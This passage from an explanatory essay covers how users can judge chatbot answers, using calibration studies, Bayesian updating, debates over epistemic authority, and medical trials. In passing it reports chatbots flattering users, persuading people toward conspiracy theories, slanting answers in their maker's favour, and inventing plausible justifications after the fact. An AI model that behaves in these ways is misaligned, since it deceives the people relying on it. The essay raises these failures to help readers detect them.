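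The people in this experiment ended up with more accurate beliefs, if the economists are right, but they may not have judged the arguments well. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, models could also talk people into conspiracy theories. So whether a conversation improves someone's beliefs depends heavily on what the chatbot argues for.

Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, describes a study in which AI-written history summaries subtly shifted readers' social and political opinions, even when the facts were accurate and the question was neutral. The influence may come from which events a summary includes and how it describes them, so a reader could check every sentence without finding an error.

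### Stated uncertainty

A remedy is useful if it makes people doubt wrong answers more than right ones. If it makes them doubt both equally, they avoid some mistakes but also reject good answers.

Chatbots could say how sure they are. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect by keeping only the ratings of explanations whose wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" for an answer to which the model gave a low probability. Both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap narrowed, so matched wording helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as well as lowering their trust. However, this was a simulation based on existing ratings, and people's own answers to the questions became no more accurate, since they could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one.

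A model's stated uncertainty can only be as informative as the confidence behind it. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), models' confidence usually scores between 0.70 and 0.85 at separating right answers from wrong ones on realistic factual questions. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to hold back more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5%. Out of 100 answers, it could give at most about 39 with confidence, and 2 of those would be wrong. The user would have to check the other 61, although 38 of them would be right.

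*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Even a chatbot that accurately reported its confidence would therefore reassure people too much about difficult questions, where they most need that confidence to be reliable.

Knowing how sure an AI system is may not lead to better decisions, and good calibration alone doesn't show users which answers are wrong. Palod and colleagues cite research by Zhang and colleagues on earlier AI systems, in which confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but didn't make their decisions more accurate.

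### Source links and opposing arguments

Source links let users check an answer, but they can also raise trust in answers nobody has checked. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), people rated how much they trusted a system's responses before and after seeing different kinds of explanation. Showing sources raised trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions. People largely ignored sources when a question was subjective, and their trust didn't always match the quality of the response.

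An experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues summarise, had more encouraging results. On general-knowledge questions, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when they were given sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. This suggests that sources can help people tell right answers from wrong ones when they can use them to check a specific fact. But for a question about the minimum wage, a link to a real study doesn't show whether other studies disagree with it.

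Showing users arguments both for and against an answer addresses this weakness by giving them reasons to doubt the answer. In the study by Palod and colleagues, these arguments raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 68% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 54% to 47%. No other material clearly improved both figures. Each group had 25 people, so the changes could be due to chance, and the method needs a larger test.

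Showing arguments for and against an answer may also be unhelpful for people who already know the subject. When people said they knew the answer immediately, they were correct 80% of the time with the answer only and 62% with arguments for and against it. These subgroups were small, but people could plausibly abandon a right answer after reading a good-sounding argument against it.

### Answering first

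Another remedy is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar methods of making people think first, using a simulated AI that gave advice on nutrition. The methods reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations alone, but people liked them less. The experiment predates modern chatbots, and it is unclear how many users would accept the extra step in everyday use.

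Answering first can help even people who know little. Suppose someone gets 35% of a set of four-option questions right, a chatbot gets 52% right, their errors are independent, and each is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. They both give the right answer on 18% of the questions and the same wrong answer on about 10%:

0.35 × 0.52 ≈ 0.18 and 0.65 × 0.48 × 1/3 ≈ 0.10

The chatbot is therefore right on about 64% of the questions where it and the user agree, and on about 47% of those where they disagree. Disagreement helps the user see which of the chatbot's answers to check, but it isn't a good reason to overrule the chatbot, which is right about twice as often as she is in those cases. People also tend to share misconceptions with the people who wrote the training text, which would make agreement less informative than in this example.

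### Warnings

Warnings are easy to add, but they only work if people notice them. When Waddell gave no special instructions, no more than 53% of readers remembered whether a person or an algorithm had written the article they had just read. When an instruction screen named the author beforehand, about 98% remembered. Users may likewise overlook a small line of text saying that a chatbot can make mistakes.

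A prominent warning can reduce trust in answers that deserve it. DiGiuseppe and Robison had people talk with ChatGPT about a belief they held that most economists consider wrong. Beforehand, the researchers told some of them that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. The stronger version of this warning also included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. It reduced persuasion by 28%, and the share of people who fully gave up the belief fell from 34% to 22%. People who saw it wrote more and argued back more in defense of their belief, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention.

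That experiment included only arguments for the experts' view, so it can't show whether the warning would have protected people from a misleading chatbot. To test whether the warning helps people tell true arguments from false ones, researchers would have to give it to one group that hears true arguments and another that hears false ones. A study by Bo and colleagues, cited by Palod and colleagues, looked at reliance on both good and bad advice. The interventions it tested made people rely less on wrong advice from language models, but didn't make their reliance more appropriate overall.

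## How much to trust an answer under each account

A user who knows that chatbots make mistakes still has to decide how much to trust a particular answer. On the reporting view, she should match her trust to the system's track record on similar questions. On the aggregation view, she should treat the answer as a poll of what people have written and ask who those people were. On the standpoint view, she should ask who made the system and what they gain from the answer, then compare the answer with a source whose makers have different interests.

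The parts of this advice are more compatible with each other than the theories behind them are. Each part helps her judge how much more likely the system is to give this answer if it is true than if it is false.

### The updating rule

Suppose a woman who takes blood pressure tablets hears that a certain herbal tea makes them less effective. She thinks there is a 10% chance that this is true. She asks a chatbot, and it says yes. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the confidence she should now have:

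posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Her prior odds, before she asked, were 10 to 90, or 1/9. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the chatbot answers yes if the claim is true, divided by the probability that it answers yes if the claim is false. If the chatbot is right about 90% of such claims, whether they are true or false, the ratio is 0.90/0.10 = 9. The posterior odds are then 1/9 × 9 = 1, so she should be 50% confident.

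If a chatbot correctly judges 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones, its yes to a claim that had a 10% chance of being true raises that chance to only 50%. The chance is much lower than 90% because most such claims are false. Out of 1,000 of them, 100 are true and 900 are false, and the chatbot says yes to 90 of the true ones and 90 of the false ones.

The 90% may also be the wrong figure. It might come from questions about common medicines, while the chatbot judges only 60% of claims about herbal remedies correctly. The ratio is then 1.5, and her confidence should rise only from 10% to 14%. The table shows how confident she should be after a yes:

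| Claims of this kind the system judges correctly | Likelihood ratio | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% | Prior of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 75% | 3 | 25% | 75% | 96% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 14% | 60% | 93% |

Using the wrong accuracy figure does little harm when an answer confirms what she had good reason to expect, but it matters a great deal when the answer is surprising. Her prior can also be wrong, and someone who has believed a myth for years will find the truth surprising. Even 14% may be enough to make her give up the tea, because she loses little by doing so.

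The likelihood ratio can be much higher when the system has to name an answer instead of saying yes or no. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a drug went on sale in 1987. She asks the chatbot for the year, and it says 1987. If it is right 90% of the time and its mistakes fall evenly on 20 other years, it would name 1987 by mistake only 0.5% of the time. The ratio is 0.90/0.005 = 180, and her confidence should rise to 95%. This advantage disappears if one wrong answer is popular, because most of the mistakes will then be that answer.

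### Finding the right track record

Published scores are easy to misread. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions that penalises wrong guesses but not abstaining. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, has the best result on the current version, with 79% of questions right, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 67, so it must have got about 12% of questions wrong. Ignoring partly correct answers, it was right about 87% of the time when it gave an answer (79/91).

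The test also has a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. Two Gemini 4 models did best, at 4%. Fable 5.2's rate would be about 57% (12/21), although only about 13% of the answers it gave were wrong. For the updating rule, a user needs to know how often the answers a system gives are right, and neither headline figure measures that.

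Scores also depend on who chose the questions. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, most models' scores fell although the models hadn't changed. Artificial Analysis (2025) also found that no model dominated all six subject areas at the test's launch.

The woman with the tablets is unlikely to find an accuracy score for questions about herbal teas. She can still work out her confidence twice, once with an optimistic accuracy figure and once with a pessimistic one. If the two results would lead her to act differently, she can ask a pharmacist.

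### Who wrote the answer and who gains from it

Where no track record exists, the aggregation view suggests estimating the likelihood ratio by asking whether people would have written the same thing if it were false. Chemists would have published a different boiling point for ethanol if their thermometers had shown one. But most of what people have written about a little-known herbal tea may come from companies that sell it, and they would call it harmless whether or not it was. A chatbot's assurance that the tea is harmless would then have a likelihood ratio close to 1, however many web pages agree. Asking the chatbot what independent studies exist is better than asking whether the tea is safe.

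On the standpoint view, the same reasoning applies to the maker, so an answer that goes against the maker's interest deserves much more weight than one that serves it. Suppose a company's chatbot would call the company's own app secure 95% of the time if it were secure and 80% of the time if it weren't. The ratio of those two rates is about 1.2, so the answer is almost no evidence that the app is secure. If the chatbot would report a security flaw 30% of the time when there was one and 1% of the time when there wasn't, the ratio for that report would be 30.

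For the same reason, agreement between sources with opposing interests is useful evidence. If a trade union and a restaurant lobby publish the same figure for how many workers earn the minimum wage, the figure is probably right. Agreement between two chatbots from rival companies is weaker evidence, because the chatbots share many errors.

A maker can also affect an answer by deciding how much evidence is enough to state something without qualification. Boulicault and Schroeder (2021), in *Public Trust in Science*, show how such a choice can make it reasonable to doubt a source that knows more than you do. In their example, a scientist reports that an insecticide harms wild bees. If she thinks losing the bees would be a catastrophe, she may report the harm as soon as she is 90% sure. Someone who worries more about losing crops might want near certainty, and could reasonably decline to accept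 her report while still respecting her expertise.

Boulicault and Schroeder discuss two remedies. The philosopher Stephen John would have scientists publicly assert only what very strong evidence supports, so that almost anyone could accept it. But the public might then never hear that a substance is 70% likely to cause cancer. Schroeder would let democratic procedures set the standard, which would allow such warnings but would be slow and expensive. Boulicault and Schroeder suggest using John's rule for findings of little practical importance and Schroeder's for those that could affect many lives.

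A chatbot's users have neither safeguard, because its maker decides, through training, when it states something flatly. But they can ask how likely a claim is and what the main evidence is, then judge for themselves whether that is enough to rely on. The probability a chatbot gives may be badly calibrated, but it at least shows whether a flat "yes" meant 70% or 99%.

### Replacing your own reasons or adding to them

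The updating rule combines a system's answer with what the user already believed. Some philosophers think this is a mistake when the source is a genuine authority. On their view, called preemption, the authority's answer should replace the user's own reasons rather than be added to them. Total evidence views, including Lange's, treat the answer as one reason among others, though often a very strong one.

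The main argument for preemption is the track-record argument, from the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. If a source is right more often than you are, you make more mistakes by sometimes overruling it than by always following it, as did the doctor who overruled a better skin classifier at random.

This argument assumes that you can't tell when the source is wrong, but sometimes you can. In a standard counterexample, a doctor whom a patient has always trusted tells her to take 4,000 pills an hour. Defenders of preemption reply that she should stop treating the doctor as an authority on this point, because she is more certain that nobody should take that many pills than she is of any doctor's judgement. This seems right, but it requires her to use her own knowledge about pills, which is what total evidence views recommend.

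Lange thinks AI strengthens the objections to preemption. An authority may not know everything you know, but an AI system's impressive record can lead you to assume that it has already considered your reasons. Authorities can also keep people inside a mistaken community. People can often notice when a human leader is hesitant or inconsistent, but an AI system may show no such signs. Lange's last objection is that someone who discards her own reasons may get nothing in return. A doctor who adopts an unexplained diagnosis has no way to tell what would count against it.

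Preemption has a better defence against the charge that it wastes evidence. Constantin and Grundmann argue in *Epistemic Authority* that an authority's belief usually results from a better evaluation of the same evidence the layperson has. If the layperson added her own evaluation, she would count that evidence twice. Suppose a patient starts with even odds that she has an allergy, and her rash leads her to raise the probability to 70%. She describes the rash to a reliable system, which puts the probability at 80%. If she multiplies the two sets of odds (7/3 × 4), she gets about 90%. But the 80% already takes the rash into account, so she should accept that figure.

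However, a chatbot can take into account only the information it has. If the patient hasn't mentioned that she changed her washing powder last week, the 80% doesn't account for that. Lange suggests that the patient tell the chatbot and ask again. This is usually easier than working out herself how much the new powder should change the number.

The two sides are closer in practice than their definitions suggest. Under Lange's rule, the user defers unless she has one of his four reasons not to, such as a conflicting answer from a comparably reliable authority. If none of them applies, she believes what a preemptionist would. Unlike a preemptionist, though, she has to keep thinking about the question to notice when one does apply. Lange argues that this continued thinking also helps experts keep their skills.

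### A patient and a specialist

Some people are much better placed than others to notice these reasons:

| Reason to withhold deference | A layperson with a bad headache | A dermatologist using a diagnostic system |
|---|---|---|
| The question is outside the tested area | Hard to tell, since a chatbot will answer anything | She can find out which diseases the tests covered |
| Bias or repeated errors | She sees only her own conversation | She sees results from many patients |
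| A comparable authority disagrees | She can call a nurse or doctor | She can ask a colleague |
| The system missed some evidence | Likely, but she may not know what matters | Likely, and she can recognise what matters |

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly things can go for laypeople. In the experiment, 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of medical problems and had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

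When the researchers gave the full description directly to the models, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group, and they were no better than the control group at choosing what to do. The models' scores on exam questions about the same conditions didn't predict these results either. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. So a model's score on its own doesn't show how well people will do when they use it. All three models are now old, though, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

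More deference would have helped these people, but only somewhat. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, about twice as often as their users listed one. But only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and people's final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7%. People couldn't pick out the good suggestions, and preemption is little help when an authority offers two or three answers at once.

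Much of the trouble began with the person's first message, which left out important information in 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely. A user can reduce this risk by describing every symptom and asking what else the chatbot needs to know. She can also ask again in a separate conversation to see whether the answer changes. Two people in the study described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A layperson who got both answers couldn't tell which was correct, but she would know that lying down could kill her if that advice was wrong.

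Specialists are a harder test for total evidence views, because they have good reasons of their own to add. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered multiple-choice questions. They then saw the answer given by CORA, an AI system that cites medical texts, judged whether the citations supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

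But they would have done even better by always following CORA. The study's counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions. The table shows the cases in which either CORA or the physician's first answer was right, but not both:

| In the physician's judgement | CORA was right | The physician was right |
|---|---|---|
| At least one citation supported CORA's answer | 121 | 23 |
| No citation supported CORA's answer | 50 | 25 |

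A supporting citation was a useful sign that CORA was right, but even without one, CORA was more likely to be right than the physicians. When no citation seemed to support CORA, the physicians kept 23 of their 25 right answers but failed to adopt 33 of CORA's 50 right answers. When a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, they gave up 15 of their 23 right answers.

This is good evidence for the track-record argument, though the conditions favoured CORA. The physicians had only the same written description as CORA, so they couldn't see or touch the skin as they could in a clinic. The researchers also drew their questions from the 45% for which CORA had judged its sources sufficient, whereas in a clinic a system may face questions that its sources don't cover. There were few cases of wrong advice, so the figures for them are imprecise.

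*AI Consilium* (2026) describes similar results from randomised trials, in which doctors working with AI didn't automatically outperform the AI alone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader makes diagnosis safer only if it doesn't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. The dermatologists and CORA met this condition fairly well. They were both wrong at first in only 44 decisions, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored 94%. The team could therefore have beaten either member, but the physicians weren't good enough at telling which answer to choose.

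A specialist should overrule a system with a better record only when she can name something specific that it got wrong or didn't know. A feeling that her answer is better isn't enough, because the record already shows how often such feelings are right.

### Checking a claim without a track record

No test results exist for most questions people ask a chatbot. Magnus lists five methods people use to judge claims they find online, and argues that chatbots hinder all of them to some degree.

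The first reason to trust an answer is authority, when people believe a claim because it comes from an established source. Magnus argues that chatbots lack this authority because they generate text without regard for its truth. A good test record can make up for that, unlike a company's reputation.

People also judge answers by their style. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, because people tend to learn a subject and its language together. But a model trained to predict text learns to write like an expert whether or not the content is right, so fluent text is about as likely when the answer is wrong as when it is right (a likelihood ratio near 1).

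Plausibility is a better guide, but only for rejecting answers. If a chatbot's answer contradicts something the user firmly knows, she can reject it and become more suspicious of the rest. But sounding reasonable isn't enough reason to accept an answer, because a chatbot may state a guess the same way it states a fact, whereas a person usually signals when they are guessing.

Another method is to test a source on what you already know. Magnus calls this calibration, though it differs from matching confidence to accuracy. It works with people because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where yours does. But Magnus found that a chatbot can be good on one topic and poor on a closely related one. The test is more useful the closer it is to the question you want answered. One person in the study by Bean and colleagues seems to have held back some details of the case, then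 used them to check the conditions the model suggested.

The last method is sampling, or believing only what several sources say. Asking several chatbots adds little because they share errors. Magnus wonders why anyone who will consult traditional sources anyway would ask a chatbot. One good reason is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. It might take an hour to find the right paragraph of a tax law, but only a minute to read it once a chatbot has given its number.

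The checks that still work don't rely on the chatbot's word. The simplest is to open the cited source and look for a sentence that states the claim. A page may be about the right drug but not state the claim. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians judged that only about 61% of the individual sources CORA cited supported its answer.

Users can check a chatbot's calculations by redoing them. If a chatbot calculates a raise from $12 to $15 an hour as 20%, a calculator will show that it is 25%. For a longer calculation, the user can ask for the formula and the inputs, check the sources of the inputs, and redo the calculation in a spreadsheet.

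Asking the opposite question in a new conversation helps to detect flattery. Suppose a chatbot tends to agree with whatever the question suggests, saying yes to 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones. A yes is then only 1.6 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it raises a user's confidence from 10% to just 15%. She then asks whether the opposite is true. The chatbot says no 40% of the time if the original claim is true, but only 5% of the time if it is false. A no is therefore 8 times as likely if the original claim is true, and the two answers together raise her confidence to about 58%, provided that the errors in the two conversations are independent. If the chatbot says yes to both questions, she has learned almost nothing about the claim, but she knows not to rely on the chatbot here.

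She can test a program by running it on new inputs, and check a mathematical proof with a proof checker.

When none of these checks is possible, she can ask the chatbot what would show that its answer is wrong. Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to set out the evidence behind a conclusion, how they weighed conflicting evidence, and what would overturn the conclusion. They warn that current models may instead invent a plausible explanation for an answer they had already reached. The explanation is therefore more useful as a list of things to check than as a reason to believe the answer. If the chatbot says that its estimate of job losses depends on one study of one state, she can look at that study.

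### What to do with each kind of question

The table gives each view's advice for the three kinds of question, and the last column shows where they agree:

| Question | Reporting view | Aggregation view | Standpoint view | Shared advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled fact, such as ethanol's boiling point | Accept the answer if the system does well on such questions | Accept it if many people have independently recorded the fact | Accept it unless the maker gains from the answer | Accept it for everyday use, and look it up if a mistake would be costly |
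| Disputed fact, such as whether a minimum wage rise costs jobs | Ask for a range and a probability, and lower your trust because no good track record exists | Ask which studies the answer draws on and whether they are independent | Compare it with sources whose backers want different answers | Don't accept a flat statement, and open the main studies |
| Value-laden question, such as whether abortion should be legal | Check the facts in the answer, but don't treat the conclusion as a tested result | Treat the conclusion as a sign of what authors and raters favour, and ask who is missing | Read the maker's published rules and ask for the best case on the other side | Check the facts separately, and judge the arguments yourself |

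The views agree most about settled facts, where they lead to the same action for different reasons. They differ most when a question is technical but someone has a stake in the answer. For example, a user might ask a chatbot with an excellent record on software questions to compare its maker's products with a competitor's. On the reporting view, that record gives her good reason to believe the answer. On the standpoint view, she should discount the answer, because the record probably comes from questions on which the maker had nothing to gain. The updating rule supports the standpoint view here, because she needs to know how accurate the chatbot is when its maker does have something to gain.
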